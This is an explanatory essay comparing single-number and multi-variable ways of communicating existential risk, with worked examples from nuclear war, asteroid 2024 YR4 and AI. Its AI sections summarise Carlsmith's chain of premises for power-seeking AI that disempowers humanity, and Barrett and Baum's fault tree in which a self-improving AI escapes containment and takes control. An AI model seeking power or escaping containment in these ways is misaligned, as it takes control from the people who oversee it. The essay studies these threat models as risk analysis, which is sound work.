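# Communicating existential risk: one indicator or many variables, and what each does to public action

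## What the two kinds of message are, and what counts as an effect

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. Scientists and campaigners who want governments to reduce such a risk can put the whole danger into one number, symbol or sentence, or they can set out its several causes and explain how they combine.

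Both kinds of message exist for nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit organisation that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, maintains the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the closest setting in the Clock's history. That single setting also covers climate change, biological threats and AI.

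Analysts who work with probabilities break the danger into parts. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often American or Russian leaders might launch missiles because they mistook a false alarm for an attack. In the American system they describe, a signal from one sensor leads to a first conference of operators, and a matching signal from a second sensor leads to a second conference. If the participants in the second conference have high confidence in the threat, officials brief the president, who may have half an hour to decide or almost no time. Most alarms go no further than the first stage. From 1977 to 1983, American systems produced between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year, and in four of those seven years none reached the second stage.

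The model multiplies the rate of each type of alarm by the chances of everything else that must go wrong, then adds up the types:

x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ)

Here x is the yearly rate of mistaken war, xᵢ is the yearly rate of alarm type i, and each pᵢⱼ is the probability of a further condition, such as a leader's decision to launch. In the paper's preprint, the median chance is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

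False alarms are only one route to nuclear war. Another is escalation, for which the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) collected estimates from thirty-six experts. They judged how likely an imagined crisis in 2029 was to escalate from 25 deaths to a nuclear alert, regional nuclear use, and finally a strike on an American state. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covers targeting and climate, tracing a chain from the number and location of detonations to fires, soot in the upper atmosphere, cooling, and damage to ecosystems and societies. It starts from four sizes of war, ranging from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. Its committee did no quantitative modelling, so the report gives no probability for the end of the chain. Readers can't calculate one by multiplying results across these studies, because the studies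 start from different events.

### A range of messages

A *single indicator* is one number, symbol, threshold or sentence that stands for the whole risk. Examples include the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds to midnight, the 1.5°C limit on global warming, and a researcher's p(doom), their stated probability that advanced AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

A *composite index* is a single indicator calculated from several measured variables by a stated rule. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The Doomsday Clock is not a composite index, because a board of experts sets its time by judgement.

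A *dashboard* shows several indicators side by side without merging them. The Bulletin's 2026 statement reports atmospheric carbon dioxide at 150% of its preindustrial level, the warmest year in a 175-year record and a record sea level. Those three readings would make a small dashboard if they were shown side by side.

A *multi-variable model*, such as the false-alarm model, presents several causes or hazards separately and, unlike a dashboard, also shows how they combine. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute a scenario's probability as a series of conditional probabilities, each assuming that the previous event has happened.

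These are points on a range, and real messages often fall between them. At one end, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 interrelated ways a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that bear on them, but gives no overall probability because estimating one would have taken too much guesswork. A companion paper, *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018), splits the consequences into five branches: heat, blast, radiation, electromagnetic pulse and human perceptions. At the other end, the Bulletin publishes its one number, a clock time, alongside pages on each danger and a list of remedies. Someone who reads all of that gets something close to a multi-variable account, even though the headline gives only the clock time. Conversely, a journalist who quotes only "0.9% a year" from the false-alarm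 paper turns a model into a single indicator. Studying what a message does to people therefore means classifying the version that reached them.

### What else changes when the number of variables changes

Short warnings usually differ from technical ones in several ways, and four of these differences are easy to mistake for a difference in the number of variables.

The first is theme, the kind of harm the message is about. A single figure can describe an ordinary harm, such as the more than 60,000 heat-related deaths that Europe has had in three of the last four years, according to the Bulletin's statement. A long causal account can describe extinction. Theme is one part of *framing*, the choice of what a message stresses and how it presents the facts.

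Tone is another part, and it can also change while the number stays the same. When Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, accepted a peace prize in Seoul in September 2026, the Clock was still at 85 seconds. She said the Clock does not predict the future and called the remaining time "a lifeline, a ladder, a way out", according to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). Another speaker could have used the same figure to frighten the audience.

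Severity is how high the stated risk is. It depends partly on choices unrelated to the number of causes, such as the time period the figure covers. If the false-alarm model's median rate of 0.9% a year held constant, the risk would be about 9% over ten years and 36% over fifty. All three figures describe the same model, but a reader would probably find the last one most alarming.

The uncertainty a message expresses is also separate from the number of variables it presents. "About 0.9% a year" and "somewhere between 0.02% and 7% a year" each describe one quantity, but the second expresses much more uncertainty about it. A writer can also list six causes and give a confident point estimate for each.

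Suppose a researcher shows half of a sample the Doomsday Clock and the other half a page from a risk journal, and the Clock group worries more. The Clock is simpler, but it is also about apocalypse, has a frightening tone, implies great danger and gives no error bars. Any of these could have produced the difference. A fair test would hold theme, tone, severity and uncertainty fixed and vary only how many causes the reader sees. Even then, describing more causes takes more words, and a longer text may lose readers through its length alone.

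### From attention to a change in policy

A warning can "work" in several senses. The outcomes below run roughly in order, from first contact with the warning to the result its senders want.

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the warning and remember it | Media coverage, tests of recall |
| Understanding | They grasp what it claims | Comprehension questions |
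| Belief | They accept that the danger is real | Stated agreement or probability |
| Concern | They worry about it | Ratings of worry, rankings of issues |
| Policy support | They approve of a measure | Survey answers on a treaty or law |
| Action | They do something to bring the measure about | Votes, petitions, protests, donations, letters to representatives |
| Change in policy | A government adopts the measure | Laws, treaties, budgets |

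*Salience* is relative concern, or how high an issue ranks in people's minds compared with others. A person can be terrified of nuclear war and still vote based on food prices. The action in the sixth row is usually called *mobilisation*.

People can stop at any step, for different reasons. A reader may remember the Clock but mistake it for a forecast. Another may understand the claim but reject it, perhaps because she distrusts its source. People who believe the claim may still not worry if the danger feels remote. Worry leads to support for a measure only if people have some sense of *efficacy*, the belief that an action is possible and would reduce the danger. Without it, fearful people may become resigned.

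The gap between support and action also has an economic explanation. Approving of arms control in a survey takes no effort, but campaigning for it takes time, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Jason Matheny argued in 2007 that extinction risks are market failures because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from investing in reducing them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes the passage at length.

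Action can fail too. A national government may ignore its citizens, and a treaty needs the agreement of a foreign government that those citizens cannot vote out. The Bulletin complains in its 2026 statement that the major powers, far from heeding the previous year's warning, became more aggressive. The Clock is famous, so lack of attention does not explain this. (It does not follow that the warning had no effect, since nobody knows how the same governments would have behaved without it.)

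These losses multiply. If half of the people who reached each outcome went on to the next, about 31 of every 1,000 who noticed a warning would take action. A message that doubled attention but halved the share who moved from concern to support would leave the number who take action unchanged. So a large effect on recall or worry is weak evidence of an effect on politics.

The order is not strict either. Some voters back a measure because their party does, without understanding the danger, and officials sometimes act on a briefing the public never sees.

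### The case for each kind of message

Advocates of simple messages start at the top of the table, arguing that people cannot act on what they do not notice or remember, and that few will read a fault tree. Matheny also doubted that people grasp very large numbers of deaths or very small probabilities well, which favours a symbol over a statistic. This counts against some single indicators too, since 0.9% a year is itself a small probability. Critch and Krueger chose to write about extinction rather than global catastrophes in general, partly because a concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid makes discussion more focused. Strictly, that supports a clear theme rather than a single number, though people who favour one number often reason the same way.

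Advocates of detailed models reply that a single figure, such as a clock time, leaves out the causes, remedies and uncertainty that a government would need to know about in order to act. In the false-alarm study, for example, the median estimate falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders longer to check an alarm. Keeping both countries' forces at lowered alert half the time instead reduces it to 0.5%. The study also compares causes. In its model, ordinary false alarms produce at least ten times as many mistaken attack warnings as nuclear terrorism does.

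Detail also shows where remedies conflict. Baum and colleagues point out that keeping missiles on high alert may deter an enemy's attack while raising the chance of an accidental launch. A figure for the total risk does not help a minister make that choice unless someone recalculates it for each option.

The Carnegie Endowment exercise provides the most striking evidence of uncertainty. For one crisis with China, the experts' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If an organiser had published only the median, readers would have taken it for knowledge. The breakdown into steps of escalation was more useful than the overall estimate, because the same experts were fairly consistent, from one workshop to the next, about which steps it would help most to make less likely.

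However, when the organisers asked participants for one practical way to reduce the risk at the step that mattered most by their own estimates, they often struggled to name any. A detailed account can identify the most dangerous step without giving policymakers a way to address it.

Both camps make claims about how people respond, which good risk analysis cannot settle. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) states that the way analysts frame and present risk information has "a powerful effect" on how people understand it and use it in decisions. Its summary cites no experiment for this. The statement is plausible, but it does not establish whether a clock or a model has the better effect, or on which of the seven outcomes.

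### What the evidence can establish

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different messages and compare what they say or do afterwards. An experiment run within a questionnaire is usually called a *survey experiment*. Random assignment means the groups should be alike on average in everything but the message, so a difference larger than luck would explain is an effect of the message. No other method isolates causes as well. But the participants have agreed to read a text they might have scrolled past at home, most studies measure answers given minutes later, and no rival politician is disputing the warning. Such experiments therefore provide strong evidence about understanding, belief and concern, weaker evidence about attention and lasting action, and almost none about changes in policy.

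A before-and-after survey asks the public the same question on either side of a real warning. It can show whether opinion changed, and by how much, under the conditions in which people actually get the news. The cause is harder to establish, because other things happen between the two dates. When the Bulletin moved the Clock in January 2026, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire. A rise in nuclear worry that winter could have come from the Clock, the treaty's expiry or the wars in the news.

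Historical cases are often the only evidence on the last outcome. The Carnegie Endowment study recounts one reported by the journalist Bob Woodward. In autumn 2022, American intelligence put at 50% the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The fear that followed apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Documents and memoirs can establish that sequence and the reasons officials gave. They show that a single probability can be part of what moves a government, but not what the same officials would have done if given a long account of Russian doctrine without a number. The recorded cases may also be unrepresentative, because writers tend to remember warnings that came before a treaty and forget the many that were followed by no action.

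## How several variables are reduced to one number

To turn a multi-variable model into a single indicator, an analyst needs a rule for combining the parts. Four rules cover most cases.

A weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ, multiplies each variable by a weight for its importance and adds the results, so an improvement in one variable can make up for a decline in another. A product, Π xᵢ, multiplies the variables together. If they are the probabilities of independent events, the product is the chance that all of them happen. The worst-case rule, max(xᵢ), keeps the largest value and discards the rest. The fourth rule gives the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs:

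P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Each (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that event i does not happen. Their product is the chance that none of the events happens, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

### One change, five results

Suppose the world faces three possible catastrophes, with annual probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.998), or about 1.69%. A treaty then halves the first risk to 0.5%, while a new technology doubles the third to 0.4%. The combined risk falls by almost a fifth, to about 1.39%, even though one of the three risks has doubled.

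Other rules give other headlines for the same change.

| Rule | Before | After | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one occurs | 1.69% | 1.39% | Falls by 18% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.57% | 0.47% | Falls by 18% |
| Weighted sum, third danger counts five times as much | 0.36% | 0.43% | Rises by 20% |
| Worst case | 1% | 0.5% | Halves |
| Product (all three in one year) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | No change |

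Someone could defend the weight of five if the third catastrophe were much more likely than the others to kill everyone. Calculation alone can't establish this, so whoever picks the weights also decides whether the public hears good or bad news. The Doomsday Clock's board also weighs dangers, but outsiders cannot see the weights. A dashboard showing the three risks separately would avoid this problem, but it would not give the public a single headline number.

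Calculating the 1.69% also requires assuming that one catastrophe does not change the chance of another. The total would be 1% if the two less likely catastrophes struck only in years when the most likely one did, and 1.7% if no two could strike in the same year. Dependence between rare events can therefore lower the total somewhat but hardly raise it.

The chance of two disasters at once depends far more than the total does on whether the dangers are linked. For the first two dangers, it is 1 in 20,000 a year if they are independent and 1 in 200 if the second comes only with the first. A society that could recover from a war or a pandemic might not recover from both, and the total does not show how likely that combination is. These limits also do not help if the original estimates were wrong. If war makes pandemics more likely, an analyst who estimated the pandemic risk from peacetime records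 has started with too low a figure.

### Chains of necessary steps

In the example, any one event is enough for a catastrophe, but in other arguments every step must happen. If there are six steps and each has a probability of 80%, the combined probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. Someone can therefore think every step likely and the conclusion improbable, and small disagreements about the steps can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

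Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made an argument of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered whether all of the following would be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
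3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them. The result was about 5%, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to every premise can double the result. If all six had the same probability, raising it from 61% to 68% would raise the overall estimate from about 5% to about 10%.

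It is easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and forgetting this biases the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control, which would make all six steps certain, and a 50% chance that each step has a probability of only 60%. Each step taken alone is then 80% likely. Multiplying the six gives 26%, but the correct answer is 52%, because the first case alone accounts for 50 percentage points. If the first step happens, that is evidence that AI is very hard to control, so the second step's probability should be 85% and those of later steps higher still. Carlsmith warned about multi-step arguments and added an appendix on their problems.

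The result is also too low as an estimate of the whole risk, because it omits other routes to catastrophe. The 5% covers only futures in which all six premises hold, and Carlsmith noted that there are many other ways to worry about AI. If the other routes together carried an independent risk of 3%, the total would be about 8%.

Uncertainty about each step also means choosing which kind of average to report. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If two forecasters say 0.1% and 10%, their ordinary average is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 1%. The choice of average alone can therefore change the headline number fivefold. When a commenter on the forum objected that the essay was too confident in the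 geometric mean, Bates agreed that there was a reasonable case for ordinary averages too.

A chain of premises lets a critic accept five and dispute the sixth. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as closely related claims and reviews the evidence for a selection of them. One claim is that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can investigate that claim directly, unlike an overall estimate such as 5%.

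### A fault tree for superintelligence

Many dangers can arise by several routes, each with several steps. A *fault tree*, a method from the nuclear industry, can represent both the routes and the steps. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, so their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, so the at-least-one formula applies.

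In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it could dominate the world, then uses that power to cause a catastrophe.

The top event occurs only if six conditions all hold. Three concern capability: self-improvement can produce superintelligence, someone builds the seed AI, and containment fails. The other three concern safety: people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

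Further layers break down some of these conditions. The two main ways to get a seed AI, joined by OR, are to design a new one or to copy a whole human brain. To copy a brain, someone must scan it, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation, so these three steps are joined by AND. The AI can end up without safe goals in five ways, joined by OR: nobody tries to make its goals safe, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each can happen before or during the self-improvement.

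Each input to Barrett and Baum's tree is either true or false. They assigned no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain, so the output is the set of input combinations that lead to catastrophe. If the inputs had probabilities, the same tree would give a single number, the probability of catastrophe.

Even without numbers, the gates help show where to intervene. Under an AND gate, blocking any one condition prevents the catastrophe, while under an OR gate, preventing it requires blocking every branch. If each of the five ways that safe goals can fail has an independent 20% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 67%, and completely eliminating one lowers that only to 59%.

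The model also links remedies to particular boxes. Review boards for risky research could act on each kind of seed AI project and require containment. Restrictions in an AI's hardware or software would make escape less likely. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with a slow takeoff, but not with a fast one. Safety research applies to all five ways of failing to give an AI safe goals. Barrett and Baum drew separate arrows to the boxes because a remedy may work better on some than on others. For example, a board might catch a large project more easily than an AI that emerges from an existing network.

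Combining probabilities with the wrong logic gate ("and" or "or") can matter more than getting one of the probabilities wrong. The paper first describes containment as failing if either limits on takeoff or containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then says both must fail. The second version fits the paper's definition of containment. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 25% with "and" but 75% with "or".

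The tree covers only AI that improves itself and seizes control, and its "other" boxes would be the hardest to put numbers on. The practical difficulty remains a decade later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, says that work on AI catastrophe has identified actors, capabilities and pathways, but is hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or deciding which safeguards should come first.

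### What p(doom) leaves out

Carlsmith's 5% is a p(doom) with its definition, date and conditions attached. People who quote the number alone usually lose all three.

The same future could count as doom under one definition of existential catastrophe but not another. Under Carlsmith's sixth premise, the permanent loss of human power is an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic.

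As with false alarms, the probability of catastrophe depends on the time span. At a constant yearly risk, 5% by 2070 would become about 8% by 2100. Someone who sees a 50% chance that anyone builds dangerous AI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, can truthfully answer "10%" assuming it is built, or "5%" overall. People who give such figures rarely make clear what precautions they assume. A reader replying to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) pointed out that an astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes. AI has no comparable baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of developing products.

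Listeners also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would have used that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Some critics argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from the record of similar events, or by deduction from a reliable theory. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened, and no reliable theory of AI exists, so forecasters have only personal judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster,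 a person with a strong record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the reply that we can trust forecasters with good records, because a good record on elections cannot show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead. This figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, under otherwise similar assumptions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone could expect a person to answer.

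Their last argument is political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess does not provide one. They would let forecasters keep publishing their estimates and reasoning, and would have governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. The forum's summary lists two of the reasons: forecasts let people see who predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement scenarios and predictions in words. The first reason only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of AI milestones but doubt that skill at these forecasts carries over to predicting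 extinction.

Carlsmith had already made a stronger reply in 2021, arguing that people's actions express bets about the future even when they state no odds. A minister who decides against restricting AI has in effect judged the risk too small to justify restrictions. Another reader asked how the essay could treat the risk as so uncertain yet be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The essay does make this claim about restrictions, which is also a forecast about something without precedent. It defends the claim by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. The deepest disagreement is therefore about who has to justify what, and better forecasting would not resolve it.

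Both sides could accept some limits on how people use p(doom). An estimate built from stated premises is closer to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask for than a survey average is, though its inputs are still judgements. Carlsmith hoped more to lay out the arguments for debate than to promote a number.

### Two scales for one asteroid

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impact as an exception among existential risks, because physics and a record of thousands of small impacts support estimates of its probability. Even so, astronomers summarise the danger in two quite different ways.

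The Torino scale combines the chance of an impact and the destruction it would cause into a whole number from 0 to 10 for the public. A 0 means practically no danger, and a 10 means a certain collision with global consequences. Astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology created the scale in 1999, and its wording changed in 2005 to avoid needless alarm (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*).

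Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Milani and colleagues (2002) proposed for comparing large numbers of possible impacts:

Palermo value = log₁₀(P / (f_B × T)), where f_B = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is its energy in megatons of TNT, and f_B is the yearly background frequency of impacts at least that powerful. The formula compares the probability that the known asteroid hits Earth with the probability that any object of similar or greater energy does so before then. A value of 0 means the two probabilities are equal, and each point above or below 0 means a tenfold change in their ratio.

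The asteroid 2024 YR4 provided a test of both in early 2025. It could have hit Earth on 22 December 2032, and the estimated probability of impact peaked on 18 February 2025, 7.84 years before that date. Three centres calculated the probability separately. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives the peaks as 3.1% at NASA's centre, 2.8% at the European Space Agency's (ESA's) and 2.3% at NEODyS in Italy.

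Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* puts the impact energy at about 8 megatons. The asteroid's mass and speed give a similar figure. The Wikipedia article *2024 YR4* reports a NASA mass estimate of 220 million kilograms, assuming a diameter of 55 metres. A NASA table in Research & Development World gives an approach speed of 13.26 km per second, which Earth's gravity would increase to about 17.3 km per second. Half the mass times the square of the higher speed is 7.9 megatons.

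On the Torino scale, an object of this size with at least a 1% chance of impact rates a 3. All three peaks exceed 1%, so the answer is 3 whichever centre is right. On the Palermo scale, using ESA's 2.8%:

f_B = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 a year

Palermo value = log₁₀(0.028 / (0.0057 × 7.84)) ≈ −0.20

This matches the peak value in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). NASA's estimate of 3.1% gives −0.16, and the Italian estimate of 2.3% gives −0.29. A value of −0.20 means that the asteroid posed about 63% of the background risk over the same period.

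The two scales rank past asteroids differently, as ESA's figures for their peak ratings show.

| Asteroid | Possible impact | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | 4 | +1.07 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | 1 | +0.18 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | None (over 100 years away) | +0.17 |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | 3 | −0.20 |

A newspaper using the Torino scale would have given 2024 YR4 more space than 2002 NT7, but a specialist using the Palermo scale would have ranked 2002 NT7 higher.

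The Palermo value is less exact than it looks because it depends heavily on its inputs. The Watchers (2025), a news site on natural hazards, reported that the asteroid could release 5 megatons if it was 40 metres wide and more than 100 if it was 90. With the same 2.8% probability of impact, 5 and 100 megatons give Palermo values of −0.37 and +0.68.

The background frequency matters even more. The formula implies an 8-megaton impact about every 176 years, but in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's centre, gave the average interval for this size as about 5,000 years. With that interval, the value would be about +1.25, or 18 times the background. ESA wrote "every few thousand years" in its first public notice (2025) and "every few centuries" in its March newsletter. So even when the probability of impact is calculated from physics, the score depends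 on a convention about the background frequency.

Neither scale indicates who would be hurt. For a hypothetical exercise, NASA (2026) described a multi-variable model that simulates how asteroids with a range of properties enter the atmosphere and break up, then estimates the blast, heat and tsunami damage and the number of people affected.

### How the odds reached the public

Before most people had heard of the asteroid 2024 YR4, ESA and NASA knew that its estimated chance of hitting Earth would probably rise. Each new observation shrinks the region where the asteroid might be on the critical date. While Earth is still inside that region, it fills a growing share of it, as ESA (2025) explained on the day the estimate peaked. If the region is 100 Earths long, the chance is about 1%, and if it shrinks to 33, the chance is about 3%. When a further observation shrinks the region so that it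 no longer includes Earth, the chance drops sharply.

According to Farnocchia's slides, the three centres agreed in January to tolerate small differences between their probabilities but to cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. On 29 January ESA published a figure of 1.2% and warned that such probabilities often rise before falling to zero. It advised other European organisations to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. That evening the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the United Nations, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

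NASA's published impact probability then rose to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.1%, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025). It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% the day after. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004%.

The Torino rating stayed at 3 while the estimated probability of impact more than doubled, and dropped only when that probability fell below 1%. In Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, the astronomer Richard Binzel called the shifting odds "perfectly natural" and explained that a 3 means scientists expect further observations to rule out an impact. The coarse scale spared people the daily changes, but it also hid the rise in risk between late January and 18 February.

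Borzych, a fellow working in the NASA office responsible, reports that journalists often asked why the odds kept changing. He judges the communication a success on the whole, because NASA and ESA were open and most coverage was accurate. His assessment covers the messages and the press, but does not measure what the public understood or feared.

The worst error he describes came from a more detailed message. NASA had declined to publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because it would leave out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would miss. An amateur posted a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper redrew it and wrongly added countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

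## Why one number might move people, and why it might not

Psychologists and economists have several theories about how people respond to figures, lists and warnings. Some support using a single indicator and others a detailed account, but they mostly concern different outcomes, so more than one can be right. Almost none of the classic studies dealt with existential risk. Researchers asked about CD players, meeting places, causes of death and tetanus injections, so applying their results to nuclear war or AI is a guess until someone tests it.

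### Attention and memory

The most familiar argument for using one number is that people have little attention to spare. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in 1971 that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so a world rich in information is short of attention. Memory is limited too. In a classic 1956 review, the psychologist George Miller found that people can repeat back only about seven unrelated digits or words after hearing them once. That limit leaves room for a clock time but not for a list of fourteen ways a nuclear war could begin.

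This predicts only better attention and recall, and it applies mainly to unrelated items. Miller noted that people remember far more when they can group items into familiar units, and a causal story may help in the same way. Someone who would forget six separate causes might remember that a false alarm led to a launch, the launch to fires, and the fires to failed harvests.

### Whether people can judge the figure

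People can remember a number and still have no idea whether it is high or low. Psychologists call the ease of making that judgement *evaluability*. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested its importance by asking 202 Chicago students what they would pay for a CD player. One player had 0.003% sound distortion and held 5 discs, while the other had 0.01% and held 20. Among students who saw only one player, those shown the 20-disc model offered more, because students could judge the number of discs but not the distortion. Hsee told other students that most players had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. Among those who saw only one player, the 5-disc model now drew higher offers, because the range let students see that its distortion was low.

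Warnings usually reach people one at a time, like the players in this experiment. A risk of 0.9% a year comes with no range to judge it against, so a reader may ignore it. The Doomsday Clock has an end point, midnight, and the Bulletin adds that the hands have never been closer to it. Lina Khan called a 15% p(doom) optimistic, which shows how much a listener's judgment of a number depends on the range they have in mind.

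The theory therefore implies that figures are easier to judge with a reference point, but not that fewer figures are better. A dashboard of six indicators, each with a normal range and a danger level, could be easier to judge than a bare probability. A figure can also be easy to judge without being accurate. The Clock's scale is a convention, whereas Hsee's range described real products.

His participants were students making hypothetical purchases, and even when given the range, they rated their understanding of the distortion figure at only 2.53 on a four-point scale, up from 1.98 without it. The general pattern has more support. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed when they saw options side by side. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, found such reversals in politics and law too, but argued that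 the experiments do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable. A minister comparing several policies may give weight to a probability that a newspaper reader who sees it alone ignores.

### A marker that everyone knows

A number can also help people act together, even if they learn nothing from it about the danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most of his respondents, who were from New Haven, Connecticut, chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it.

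Governments that want to limit a danger must agree where to stop, and protesters must agree what to demand. A single well-known threshold can help them agree, while a dashboard with six thresholds lets them disagree about each one. The theory predicts better coordination among people who already want to act, so its effects should appear in action and changes in policy. A survey experiment would not detect these effects, because each respondent answers alone. Laboratory games in which a group must jointly stay on the safe side of a threshold come closer to testing the theory.

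Schelling's sample was small and informal, and his respondents may have chosen Grand Central because trains from New Haven arrive there. They also had no reason to prefer different answers. A government that expects to gain from new missiles or faster AI development does, and it may reject the number. A simple number becomes a focal point only if people know that others know it, so a figure that only specialists have read cannot serve as one.

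### Why naming the parts can raise the probability

Support theory gives a reason to expect more from a detailed account. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set it out in *Support Theory* (1994). They held that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Their formula is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them must be true. The support for A, s(A), is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads the description of A. A reader may think of little evidence for "a global catastrophe", but "a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control" leads them to consider each danger, and the total support for the parts is usually greater than the support for the whole.

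Suppose the support for "a global catastrophe this century" is 1 and for "no catastrophe" is 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. If naming three causes produces support of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1.8 and the judged probability rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%, although the reader has learned no new facts. Naming ways the century could go well has the opposite effect. If that raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 13, the probability would fall to 1.8/14.8, or about 12%.

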